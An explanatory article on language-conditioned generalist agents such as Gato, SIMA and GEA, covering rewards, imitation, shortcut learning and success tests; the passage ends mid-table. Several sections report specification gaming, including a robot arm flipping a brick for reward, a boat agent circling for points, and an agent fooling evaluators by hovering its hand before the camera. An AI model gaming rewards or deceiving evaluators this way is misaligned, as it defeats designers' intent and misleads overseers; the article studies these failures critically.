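# Language-conditioned generalist agents: specifying tasks by instruction instead of reward

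## How a task is given to an agent: rewards, demonstrations and instructions

A language-conditioned generalist agent is a single learned system that can carry out many different tasks and that a user directs with instructions in ordinary language. Some of these systems drive robot arms, while others play video games through a keyboard and mouse. Well-known examples are Gato and the SIMA agents, both from the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and vision-language-action models (VLAs), a family of robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers train one system on recordings of many tasks instead of programming each task's goal separately. Afterwards, a person types "pick up the bowl" and expects the robot to lift it.

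Whether an agent follows an instruction depends on how the instruction is linked to its behavior. In older systems, a person wrote that link by hand as a reward formula, and the difficulties with such formulas explain much of the appeal of instructions.

### Rewards written by hand

An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In symbols, π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a after observing o, where o may include a memory of earlier observations and actions. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a policy by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function r(s, a), which scores the agent's action a in the state s of the world, and an algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total score over an attempt of T steps:

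maximize over π: E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) ]

Here E is the average over everything random, such as the objects' positions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) extends this to an agent with many tasks by giving every task g its own reward function r_g and also averaging over tasks and environments. The designer has to express everything they want from the agent through these functions. Zhu takes them as given and notes in a footnote that designing them is an engineering problem in its own right, since a robot's reward may have to cover success, speed, energy use and safety.

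A Lego experiment shows how specifying a task by reward can go wrong. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one brick on another. With a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 otherwise, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps: 0.125 when the fingers came close to the first brick, and 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". One version of the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent earned it by flipping the brick over. In another version, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

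Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain the flip in *Specification gaming*. The reward tracked the height of the brick's bottom face, and turning the brick upside down raises that face. They use "specification gaming" to mean behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions are easy to write down after watching the failure but much harder to write beforehand, and a household robot would need such conditions for every chore someone might ask for.

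### Demonstrations, and sentences attached to them

A designer who cannot write down what counts as stacking can still demonstrate it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the course. The first possible remedy the post lists is learning from demonstrations. Nearly all people finish the race, so an agent that imitates them would finish it too.

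A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and actions in which someone does the task. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to predict the recorded actions and has no reward in its training objective. An instruction-conditioned policy takes one more input, the instruction ℓ, and becomes π(a | o, ℓ). Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, trained such a policy for a simulated robot arm. Written as a loss, a number that training tries to make small, the language part of the objective is

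L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_t, ℓ)

where θ stands for the adjustable weights of the network and the sum runs over every time step t of every demonstration in the dataset, each with its own instruction. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 1, that step adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. No term in the sum depends on whether the drawer opened or the bowl left the table. Zhu lists what this costs: small errors carry the agent into situations that no demonstrator ever met, where it makes further errors, and nothing in the objective pushes it beyond the quality of its demonstrations.

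Lynch and Sermanet recorded behavior first and added instructions afterward. They had people use the arm to play freely with the objects on a simulated desk, then cut the recordings into clips of a second or two. For less than 1% of the data, untrained annotators watched the clips and wrote the instruction they would give the agent to get from the first frame to the last. For the rest, the final frame of each clip served as the goal, so the network could learn most of its motor control without language.

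The network's weights no longer change when a user types an instruction. The instruction selects a behavior the network has already learned, so "open the drawer" produces one behavior and "press the green button" produces another. Which behavior a sentence selects depends on the pairs of clips and sentences used in training. If no annotator wrote the sentence, the outcome depends on which familiar sentences the network treats as similar to it. Lynch and Sermanet built their policy on top of a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and the policy could then handle thousands of new synonym instructions, in 16 languages, without further demonstrations.

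Researchers had worked on language goals for decades before this, mostly with some explicit check of success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli et al., 2019) describes early systems that parsed the instruction into a formal language and later ones that fed the sentence and the observation together into a neural network. Training such a network by reinforcement learning requires an automatic check that the agent did what the sentence asked. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill et al., 2018) pointed out that a hand-written check amounts to a full interpreter of the instruction language, and instead trained a reward model, a learned scorer of success, on examples of finished states. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara et al., 2019) also learned rewards from commands, and argued that these transfer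 to new environments better than language-conditioned policies do. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau et al., 2018) kept the interpreter but simplified the language. Its agents move about a grid of rooms and follow instructions in a small artificial subset of English, and a program verifies the result. On the hardest of its 19 levels, imitation learning reached 77%, which *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert et al., 2020) raised to 90.4% with a better network. Lynch and Sermanet used neither a verifier in training nor an artificial language.

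### One bowl and three rules

One of the easiest BabyAI levels puts a single object in an empty room and tells the agent to go to it. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues note that an agent can solve this level without understanding any language. Larger datasets can have the same weakness in a less obvious form, as a small invented example shows.

A table has a bowl on the left and a cup on the right. In every demonstration the instruction is "pick up the bowl" and the arm reaches left. At least three rules reproduce this behavior:

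- The object rule: find the thing that the instruction names and reach for it.
- The left rule: if the instruction contains "bowl", reach left.
- The habit rule: make whatever movement usually goes with this scene, regardless of the instruction.

Only the object rule involves grounding, which means connecting a word to the thing it refers to in the scene the agent now sees. But the object rule, the left rule and the habit rule all give the recorded movement a probability of 1, and since log 1 = 0, each has a loss of exactly zero. Recording the same demonstration another thousand times might help the arm grip more steadily, but it would add zero to each rule's loss and so provide no information about which rule is right.

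Two policies that behave identically on every pair of observation and instruction in the dataset have the same loss, however differently they behave elsewhere. The network's design, its starting weights, or whatever it learned before must therefore determine which one training produces. There is little reason to expect these to favor the intended rule. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, suspect that they often favor rules that rely on the scene, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first and the pictures in robot datasets differ from one another far more than the sentences do.

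Two further demonstrations change the situation.

| Scene and instruction | Demonstrator | Object rule | Left rule | Habit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl left, cup right: "pick up the bowl" | left | left | left | left |
| Bowl right, cup left: "pick up the bowl" | right | right | left (wrong) | no habit yet, so it can adopt "right" |
| Bowl left, cup right: "pick up the cup" | right | right | no prediction, so it can adopt "right" for "cup" | left (wrong) |

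Moving the bowl eliminates the left rule, because a policy that still gives the rightward movement a probability of only 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on each step of that demonstration. It doesn't eliminate the habit rule, because the rearranged table looks different and the policy can learn a separate habit for it. To eliminate the habit rule, the engineers have to keep the scene the same and change the instruction. The same picture then appears with two different movements, and a policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than split its probability between them. If both instructions are equally common, its average loss at the moment of choice cannot fall below 0.69, however long it trains.

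Even with these additions, a policy could reach left for "bowl" in the original arrangement and right in every other case. It would fit all three rows but fail when someone asks for the cup on the rearranged table. A fourth demonstration, showing that case, would rule this policy out, but the demonstrations still wouldn't cover bowls in the middle of the table, bowls of another color, or tables with two bowls. Each new demonstration removes only the rules that disagree with it.

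A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data but differs from the intended rule in new situations. Engineers can also use the added rows of the table as tests if they keep them out of training. A counterfactual test changes the instruction or the scene so that a different action becomes correct. A policy that relies on the left rule or the habit rule fails one of these tests.

Xing and colleagues produced a close counterpart on a physical robot arm. They further trained π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on two small sets of demonstrations. One set showed one object from one camera position, and the other showed a second object from a second position. When the robot was asked for the second object but saw the scene from the first position, it made the movements for the first object. It succeeded 20% of the time on the untrained pairings of camera and instruction, and its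 shortcut score, a human rating of how far it followed the camera cue, was 0.6. The researchers then added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both positions. The shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%, although the added data did not include the tested pairings.

Variety alone does not have this effect. In a simulated version with a smaller model, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new pairings dropped to zero. The dataset was more diverse, but the task could still be identified from each picture. *LangForce* (2026) describes a direct equivalent of the habit rule in trained VLAs, where policies learn p(a | v), the probability of an action given the visual input v alone. For the left rule, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the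 same remedy as the second row of the table, which is to use one instruction in scenes that look different and require different actions.

### Two views of what diverse data can settle

One objection is that the bowl example is contrived because it has so little variety. A generalist agent meets the word "bowl" in many instructions, on different tables, next to different objects, and with different verbs. A shortcut has to work in all of these cases, and "left" fails as soon as one bowl stands somewhere else. A rule that stores a separate movement for every combination of sentence and scene must grow with the dataset, while the rule of reaching for the named object stays the same size. Because one network performs every task, it can also use what it learns about bowls from wiping them when asked to lift one. On this view, shared language and many tasks leave few workable readings of an instruction,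 and the intended one is usually among them. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Gato, expressed a version of this hope when it proposed language as "a common grounding across otherwise incompatible embodiments", that is, agents with different bodies and controls.

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) placed an agent in a simulated room with two objects. It learned to obey instructions such as "find a box" for every word in a vocabulary, but learned negated instructions such as "find a not box" for only some of those words. They then tested negation on the remaining words. After practicing negation with 6 words, the agent chose correctly 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 words and 78% with 100. The researchers suspect that the agent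 trained on few words had learned "not x" as a name for the other objects in its training set, which worked perfectly in training. That interpretation was harder to sustain with more words. In an easier test, an agent that had practiced finding every object but lifting only some of them lifted the others on command with near-perfect accuracy.

These agents learned from rewards, so the numbers do not apply directly to agents trained by behavior cloning. But the number of readings shrank as the vocabulary grew, and with 100 words the agents still got more than one answer in five wrong for an operation as simple as "not".

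All of this is consistent with the opposing view, which is that diverse data shift the uncertainty from the link between word and object to the wording of requests, the labels on the data, and the judgment of success.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, found that people leave more out of their instructions when a task has more movements. They showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked what they would tell another person to do. The answers averaged 9.1 words for tasks with a single movement and 15.8 for tasks with three or more, while the share of actions, objects and destinations named outright fell from 0.89 to 0.27. Xu and Wu then tested π0.5, a successor to π0, on 120 simulated tasks in several wordings. It succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instructions spelled everything out. Success fell by 2.8 percentage points when a reference could be understood only from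 the scene, such as "the bin on the left", by 11.1 points when the references were left out, and by 15.2 points when the instructions stated only a wish, such as "I want the objects sorted by color".

People who label examples have to settle questions that the wording of an instruction leaves open. Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether a block in the top right corner of a grid is "above" a block in the bottom left corner. They "arbitrarily" chose to make all their spatial relations mean immediate adjacency, and their reward model then had to learn this from examples. With demonstrations, annotators make such decisions clip by clip and seldom write them down. An annotator who describes a clip as "open the drawer" rather than "pull the handle" has decided that tugging at a stuck drawer does not count as following the instruction.

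Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that learned a grasping task from human feedback and fooled its evaluators by hovering its hand between the camera and the object. Behavior cloning removes human judgments of success from the training objective, but someone still decides which recordings are good enough to keep and whether the finished agent works. A high success rate can mislead that person too. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) points out that successful execution alone cannot establish whether a policy followed the instruction or inferred the task from the scene. A policy that always does the usual task for a scene will pass every test in which that task is the one requested.

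Much of the disagreement is about which kind of error people have in mind. A further demonstration can expose an error such as mistaking "bowl" for "left", and here the results of Hill, Xing and their colleagues support the optimists, provided the added data vary the right thing. The small penalty that Xu and Wu found for "the bin on the left" also supports them. A request to clear the table so that someone can work there is harder, because two sensible people might clear it differently and recordings from other households show only what is common. Extra evidence about the particular request can help. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives a language model the command "Stay away", which omits what to stay away from, along with a demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model can complete the command as "Stay away from the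 table". The command and the demonstration clarify each other, but this requires someone to provide a demonstration for that particular request, which is the effort that instructions were meant to save.

### Four questions for any such system

The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, remarks that reinforcement learning long sidestepped two matters: what goal an agent should pursue, and how to determine its progress toward that goal. For agents that take instructions, it is useful to divide these into four questions:

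1. What does the user supply? It may be a sentence, but also a recorded example, a picture, or some combination.
2. What fixed its meaning? Candidates include a programmed interpreter, the demonstrations, the annotators' labels, and earlier training on text and images.
3. What judges success? A program, a person or a learned model may do it, during training or only afterwards.
4. What remains undetermined? This covers every choice that the other three answers leave open.

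The user of the Lego arm supplied nothing at run time because the arm had only one task. The reward formula defined grasping and was also used to measure success, but its faulty version didn't specify which way up the brick should be. The user of the bowl policy supplies a sentence, which gets its meaning from the demonstrations. Training doesn't measure success, since the loss only compares movements, so whoever tries out the robot later has to judge it. If that person also keeps the bowl on the left and asks for nothing else, the test, like the demonstrations, can't distinguish among the object rule, the left rule and the habit rule.

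## Gato: 604 tasks, specified mostly by example

Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, is a single neural network that plays Atari games, captions pictures, chats with people and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. For most of its control tasks, people show Gato what to do by giving it part of a recording of a successful attempt, and it continues from there. Only some of its environments include written instructions.

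### One sequence of tokens

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It processes a sequence of units called tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. Reed and colleagues therefore had to turn every kind of data into a single sequence. They split text into word pieces numbered from 0 to 31,999 and cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A button press becomes an integer below 1,024. Joint torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, are continuous, so the researchers divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 upward. A torque of 0.5 falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

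Each moment of an episode, meaning one recorded attempt at a task, contributes its observation, then a separator, then the action. The training loss over a batch of such sequences is

L(θ) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

where b runs over the sequences, l runs over the positions in each, and s_l is the token at position l. The mask m(b, l) is 1 if that token is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. Image patches and joint readings thus help Gato to predict what follows, but it never has to predict them. On control data this amounts to behavior cloning, with everything earlier in the sequence taking the place of the observation and the instruction. Reed and colleagues chose purely supervised training for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why reinforcement learning couldn't be added.

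Gato has 1.2 billion parameters, a size chosen so that it could respond fast enough to control a robot in real time. Its context window is short, at 1,024 tokens. A game screen of 80 by 64 pixels takes 20 tokens, one per patch, and the separator and button press add two more, so the window would hold about 46 time steps of such a game.

### A successful episode as the prompt

An Atari screen usually shows which game is being played, but other tasks are harder to tell apart. In the DM Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies, a two-legged figure must stand in one task, walk in another and run in a third, with the same body, sensor readings and available torques in all three.

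Reed and colleagues used prompts instead of identifying numbers to tell Gato which task to do. In training, they placed a prompt before 25% of the sequences, taken from an episode in which the same source agent did the same task. Half of these prompts come from the end of the episode, when, for example, a stack is finished or a figure is already running, so in many domains they act as a goal. The other half come from random points in the episode. In the control evaluations, Gato by default gets a successful demonstration as its prompt and no other task label. Reed and colleagues mark the prompt as optional in their announcement of the model, which makes sense for tasks that can be identified from the scene alone.

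A recording can be ambiguous, just as a sentence can. If a robot arm in the prompt puts a red block on a blue one, the goal could be to stack those two colors, to stack those two shapes, or to make any stack at all. Gato doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity as long as the prompt identifies one of its training tasks. The limited evidence suggests that the prompt does little more than identify the task. In preliminary experiments, Reed and colleagues found that different prompt structures led to very similar performance, which they attributed to the short context window. In new environments, Gato did not perform significantly better with a prompt than without one.

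Changing Gato's goal on the real robot required further training, not just a new prompt. All of its stacking data showed red going on blue. To get it to stack blue on green, the researchers recorded 500 new demonstrations, which took almost three hours with a hand-held controller, and trained the network further on these and some simulated demonstrations. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a policy trained from scratch on the new task, so the earlier training had clearly taught it something about handling blocks. A user who wanted green on red would presumably have to record more demonstrations and train it again.

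Reed and colleagues discuss another difficulty with inferring the task from context, called self-delusion. When Gato acts, it predicts each action from a sequence that includes its own earlier actions. In training, the earlier actions in the sequence came from a competent agent and were good evidence about the task. At run time, they may be Gato's own mistakes. If the running figure slows down by accident, the sequence starts to resemble a recording of walking.

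### Where instructions do enter

The clearest case is BabyAI, a grid world with instructions in artificial English, which supplies 46 of Gato's tasks. Each task is a level, and every episode in it has a new layout and instruction, such as "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". A demonstration from another episode can therefore indicate the kind of level, but only the instruction specifies which door to open in the current episode.

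On BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI level, Gato scored 75%. An agent that ignored the instruction would be unlikely to score that high, because the level combines every kind of BabyAI instruction in a maze full of distracting objects. The specialist networks that had scored 77% and 90.4% each trained on that level alone, with a million demonstrations. Gato trained on about 100,000 demonstrations of the level, along with hundreds of other tasks. On nearly all the other BabyAI levels, it exceeded 80% of the expert score.

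In BabyAI, Gato learned English words for which programmers had already fixed every consequence. A scripted bot produced the demonstrations. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues explain that the bot doesn't interpret English, because it receives each instruction already parsed into a formal structure. The bot and the program that checks the result determine details that the wording could leave open. For example, any red door satisfies "Go to a red door." If an instruction mentions a locked door but no key, the agent still has to find the key, and the bot's demonstrations show it doing so.

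Instructions also occur in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment that accounts for 254 of the tasks. According to Reed and colleagues, 18 of its levels generate a new map for each episode and have settings that control, among other things, the difficulty of the language instructions. Another 237 levels are hand-built, keep almost the same map each time, and vary mainly in wall colors and lighting. They test different skills, such as climbing stairs, but add much less variety in language than might be expected from so many levels.

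Another listed dataset, Playroom, may contain instructions, but Gato's paper has no description of it or score for it. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), an earlier DeepMind paper, used the name for a simulated house where one person typed requests and another carried them out. If Gato's Playroom data came from there, it included requests in people's own words, but Reed and colleagues don't confirm the connection.

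### The rewards behind the demonstrations

Nobody wrote a reward function for Gato, but people had written reward functions for most of the agents it imitates. The bulk of the simulated control data came from specialist reinforcement-learning agents, each trained on its own task or group of tasks. Reed and colleagues recorded their behavior and then used the rewards a second time, to choose which episodes to keep. For each task they calculated an expert return, the best average that the specialist sustained over a window of W consecutive episodes:

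R_expert = max over j of (R_j + R_(j+1) + … + R_(j+W−1)) / W

Here R_j is the total reward in episode j. Episodes went into Gato's training data only if R_j was at least 80% of R_expert. If a specialist's best stretch averaged 200 points, the cutoff was 160.

Imitation can therefore pass on an objective that is not in the imitator's loss. If the boat-racing agent had been one of the specialists, the filter would have kept its circling, which earned the most points, and might have discarded any races it ran properly. Gato would then have learned to circle as well as it learned any other behavior. The boat race was not among Gato's tasks, and for most Atari games a high score is what the designers want. The risk is greater for a hand-built reward, like the one for lifting a Lego brick, that is a proxy for what the designers want.

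Behavior cloning does offer some protection. A cloned policy isn't trained to maximize reward, so training doesn't push it to find loopholes that its teachers missed. Engineers can also watch the recordings before training on them, but with 63 million control episodes, they could watch only a tiny sample. The problem would also be hard to catch in the evaluation, because Gato's results are measured by the same rewards. Scores are scaled so that 0% is a random agent's performance and 100% is the specialist's, so an exact copy of a specialist that exploits a loophole would score 100%.

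By that measure, Gato exceeded half of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. The 604 consist of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images. Half of the expert score is a modest bar, and its meaning varies by task. In a game, it is half of the specialist's gain over random play, while in a task that either succeeds or fails, it can mean failing about half the time. Still, a single network learned hundreds of behaviors that previously needed separate networks.

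It is less clear whether the tasks helped one another. Reed and colleagues further trained versions of Gato on four held-out tasks. Earlier training on related control tasks sped up learning in some cases but hurt performance on the Atari game Boxing. So it is fair to think of Gato largely as a compact store of its specialists' skills, from which it selects based on the scene and the prompt.

### Safety in the Gato paper

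Reed and colleagues argue in their broader impact section that tools for limiting the harm from generalist agents are underdeveloped. They warn that a physical body might lead users to see the agent as more human than it is and to trust it when it malfunctions. Skills might also carry over into the wrong setting, as when an agent learns to fight in arcade games and then fights elsewhere. They expect technical safety work to become harder when one agent operates many bodies, and they recommend research on learning human preferences, modeling uncertainty and aligning agents with human values, perhaps by extending methods developed for language models. DeepMind was not deploying Gato to any users, and the model card rules out commercial and military use.

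Gato showed little transfer in the experiments, so it was unlikely to use fighting moves in a warehouse. An inherited objective is a more immediate concern because it can produce the wrong behavior in the same setting where the agent learned it.

### Instructions in place of demonstrations

Later generalist agents replaced the demonstration prompt. DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023), a robot-arm successor to Gato, takes an image of the desired result. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) used text for every task. Their Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA), developed mainly at Apple, starts from a model already trained on text and images. Its prompt describes the body it controls, the available actions and the camera, and ends with an instruction. Atari games had no instructions, so the researchers supplied each game's name and a short description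 of its objective and rules. This makes the format uniform, but each game always has the same description, so a policy could ignore it and perform just as well.

LangR, a simulated household benchmark, is a better test of language because the same robot has to rearrange different objects on request. GEA completed 84% of the tasks when the instructions were rephrased and 96% when they involved new objects. It completed only 16% when the instructions referred to an object indirectly, and none when they depended on spatial relationships. Its average over nine such test sets was 50%.

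Specifying tasks in text did not remove the need for rewards either. Specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning had generated GEA's demonstrations for LangR and the video games, and Szot and colleagues then trained GEA itself by reinforcement learning in three domains. The reward function for picking up a named object gives the robot points for moving its hand closer, adds a bonus for the grasp and deducts points for collisions, much like the rewards for the Lego arm. This second stage of training raised the success rate from 60.5% to 82.5% on that task and from 15.5% to 50.0% on LangR. Average performance on tasks outside the three domains barely changed.

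On BabyAI, GEA scored 91.1% with 50,000 demonstrations, while Gato scored 93.2% with 4.6 million. The comparison somewhat favors GEA, because GEA's 17 levels don't include BossLevel. On Meta-World, a set of 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, GEA scored 94.7% and Gato scored 87.0%.

### The four questions for Gato

To specify a task, Gato's user supplies a recording of a successful episode and, in BabyAI, a written instruction as well. The recording is enough to specify the task because it only has to distinguish it from the others in training. In BabyAI, the programs that demonstrate and check each instruction define what it means. For most control tasks, engineers use the reward functions written for the specialist agents to select successful episodes and to score the finished agent.

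A demonstration does not show which of its features matter when a task differs from those in training, as when the blocks change places. The data also do not show whether a specialist did what its designers wanted or only what they rewarded, because a recording of the behavior looks the same in both cases.

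## SIMA: learning what instructions mean from people playing video games

SIMA, short for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, plays 3D video games by following typed instructions such as "climb the ladder" or "open the map". Google DeepMind announced it in *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (March 2024). Like Gato, SIMA learned by behavior cloning, but from recordings of people, who also supplied the instructions. Its user types a sentence instead of finding a successful episode to use as a prompt, as with Gato.

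### Pixels and a sentence in, key presses out

SIMA takes the screen image as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to a game's source code or internal state. People play through the same interface, so one policy can work across environments that have little else in common. Eight studios provided nine commercial games, including No Man's Sky (space exploration), Valheim (Viking survival), and Goat Simulator 3. The researchers added four research environments, including the Construction Lab, where agents build sculptures from blocks. Most of SIMA's tasks take about ten seconds.

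SIMA's training doesn't use game scores. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, contrast SIMA with DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, which could master a game when they had a clear objective. Many of SIMA's games are open worlds where players set their own goals, and a score would help little with an instruction like "go to the spaceship".

Two of the agent's networks were pretrained, one to match images with text and the other to predict the next frames of a video. Its language encoder, which reads the instruction, was trained from scratch. The SIMA Team wrote in 2025 that this limited the agent to the vocabulary of its annotated gameplay. The image network may have helped the agent tell a ladder from a fence, but it had to learn the word "ladder" from the players. SIMA therefore lacked the help with synonyms that Lynch and Sermanet's policy got from a language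 model.

The training loss is the behavior-cloning loss for π(a | o, ℓ), which a policy can partly satisfy by doing whatever players usually do in a scene. To strengthen the influence of the words, the researchers used a technique called classifier-free guidance when the agent acts. The network computes its raw scores for the possible actions twice, once with the instruction and once without it. Marino (2024), in *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents*, gives the rule for combining them:

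μ_guided = μ_with + λ (μ_with − μ_without)

Here μ stands for the scores and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the agent stands in a forest and someone types "open the map". Without the instruction, gathering wood scores 3 and opening the map scores 0. With it, both score 2, so the agent would choose either with equal probability. If λ is 1, the score for gathering wood drops to 2 + (2 − 3) = 1 and the score for opening the map rises to 2 + (2 − 0) = 4, which gives the map a probability of 95%. Guidance amplifies the difference that the instruction already makes to the scores, so it can't correct a word that the agent has learned wrongly.

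### Descriptions written afterward and instructions given live

The researchers paired words with actions in two ways. In the first, people played freely, watched recordings of their play, and wrote instructions that "would have led to" what they had done. In the second, one person, the setter, watched the game and gave instructions, while another, the solver, controlled the character.

A description written in hindsight is almost always true of the clip, since the annotator has seen how it ends. Hindsight descriptions also let the researchers use ordinary play, in which nobody was following instructions. However, the SIMA Team notes that these annotations are "not causally tied to the player's intent". A player who was looking for deer and picked some berries on the way may write "pick the berries", and one who misjudged a jump may write "go down to the river". Even a player who remembers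 the original plan has to decide whether to describe that or the visible result.

An invented case shows what this does to the policy. Suppose 100 clips start at the edge of a camp. In 10 of them the player walks straight to the campfire. In the other 90 the player rambles around looking for something else, and 10 of those happen to end at the fire. An honest annotator labels 20 clips "go to the campfire". By Bayes' rule, a policy that fits these clips perfectly will walk straight there with probability

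p(direct | ℓ) = p(direct) · p(ℓ | direct) / p(ℓ) = 0.10 × 1 / 0.20 = 0.5

Even though every label is correct, the agent would wander half the time when a user asks for the campfire. That rate depends on how often players wander, not on what the instruction means. The setter-solver method reduces this problem because a solver who has just heard "go to the campfire" has much less reason to wander. The SIMA Team calls the method "more causally correct" because the instruction always comes before the action.

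The method goes back to DeepMind's experiments in simulated houses, including the one in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. The Interactive Agents Team (2021) explains in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* that setters choosing freely might fall into a few habits, and the recordings would then miss skills the agent needed. So each setter received a prompt and turned it into a specific request after looking around the house. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) lists prompts for later sessions between people and agents, including "Ask the other player to lift something." In the 2021 dataset, which covers nearly three years of play, setters produced more than 778,000 different instructions.

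These instructions caused the solvers' actions, but they hardly expressed what the setters themselves wanted. Someone who asks for a book because a prompt called for lifting something has no use for the book, so they have little reason to object if the solver brings it upside down. The solver also has to interpret the request. One setter in the 2021 dataset asked the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it would roll near the clock, "or somewhere near it". The solver had to decide how near was near enough, and an agent that imitates solvers learns to judge this as they do.

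### One clip that fits several instructions

A ten-second clip from Valheim might show a player walking from a hut to a bush beside a stream, picking the raspberries and stopping. At least three instructions would have led to exactly these key presses, but those instructions call for different behavior in a scene where the bush is bare and mushrooms grow next to it.

| Instruction for the clip | What it requires when the bush is bare |
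|---|---|
| "pick the raspberries" | look for another bush |
| "get some food" | take the mushrooms |
| "go to the bush by the stream" | walk to the bare bush and stop |

All three descriptions of the clip are true, but the player may not have had any of them in mind. They may have been planning to cross the stream and stopped for the berries as an afterthought. Whichever description the annotator chooses, the policy learns to connect it with walking to a bush and pressing a key, and the clip alone doesn't show which part of that sequence the words refer to.

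Other recordings can narrow this down. If "get some food" also appears on clips where someone picks mushrooms or cooks meat, those clips are evidence that the phrase covers more than raspberries. If "go to the bush" appears on clips where the player leaves the berries alone, the policy can learn that going to the bush doesn't include picking them. Diverse data helps here, but only if annotators use both the broad and the narrow phrases in scenes where the difference matters. If they always name the most specific object they can see, the agent gets many examples of "raspberries" and few of "food".

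In a setter-solver recording, if the setter said "get some food", the solver was presumably trying to get food rather than to cross the stream. But the solver's choice of raspberries still doesn't show whether the mushrooms would have done as well.

### Three kinds of success test

The training involves no measure of success, so the researchers had to construct one for the evaluation. Marino describes a test task as a starting state, an instruction and a success criterion. The researchers used three kinds of criterion across nearly 1,500 tasks.

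In the research environments, a program checks whether the agent succeeded by reading the state of the simulated world. Marino gives the example `marker.y_pos > 0`, which is true when a marker is above a certain height. Most commercial games don't expose their internal state, but many display text when something happens, so for some tasks in No Man's Sky and Valheim a program reads the screen using optical character recognition (OCR). Marino's example is `OCR == 'raspberries'`. For everything else, people watch a video of the attempt and decide whether it succeeded. Marino writes one such criterion as `agent == upstairs`, but a person has to decide whether a landing counts as upstairs.

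The two automatic tests are handwritten specifications, and they can be wrong in the same ways as a reward function. The height rule closely resembles the reward for lifting a Lego brick, which the robot arm earned by turning the brick over. The raspberry rule would pass an agent that walked into the bush by accident. If an engineer had attached that rule to the instruction to get food, it would also fail an agent that sensibly took the mushrooms. The choice of rules also limits the choice of tasks, because on-screen text can confirm that a player has collected raspberries but not that a shelter looks welcoming.

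Unlike the Lego arm, SIMA never trains on these rules, so an undeserved success is more likely to be luck. But the engineers' design choices can still create some pressure to exploit the rules. In the earlier house experiments, the Interactive Agents Team used scripted reward models only for evaluation, but also called these tests central to improving the agent, so a design that did well by exploiting a faulty rule would have had a better chance of being kept.

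The researchers made some of the criteria stricter than a check of the final state. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), SIMA's technical report, explains that many tasks in the research environments include distractor objects, and that an agent fails as soon as it handles one, even if it would have gone on to the right object. Human judges were told to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first. These rules penalize the rambling that hindsight labels can teach. In setting them, the researchers also decided what an instruction means, because "go to the campfire" doesn't forbid a detour and many people would accept one. A later version of the tests required on-screen text to stay visible for several seconds, which contributed to lower scores for the 2024 agent.

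### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

Success was higher in the research environments than in the more complex commercial games, and Construction Lab was the hardest of the research environments. The technical report shows each environment's success rate only in a bar chart. *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the rate in Goat Simulator 3 at 40%. Marino suspects that the agent struggles most with tasks that require precise control.

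To find out whether training on many games helps, the researchers trained a specialist for each environment, using the same kind of network but only that environment's recordings. They set each specialist's score to 100% and compared other agents with it. The three figures below the specialist are approximate readings from Google DeepMind's chart.

| Agent | Average score relative to the specialist |
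|---|---|
| Specialist, trained on the tested environment alone | 100% |
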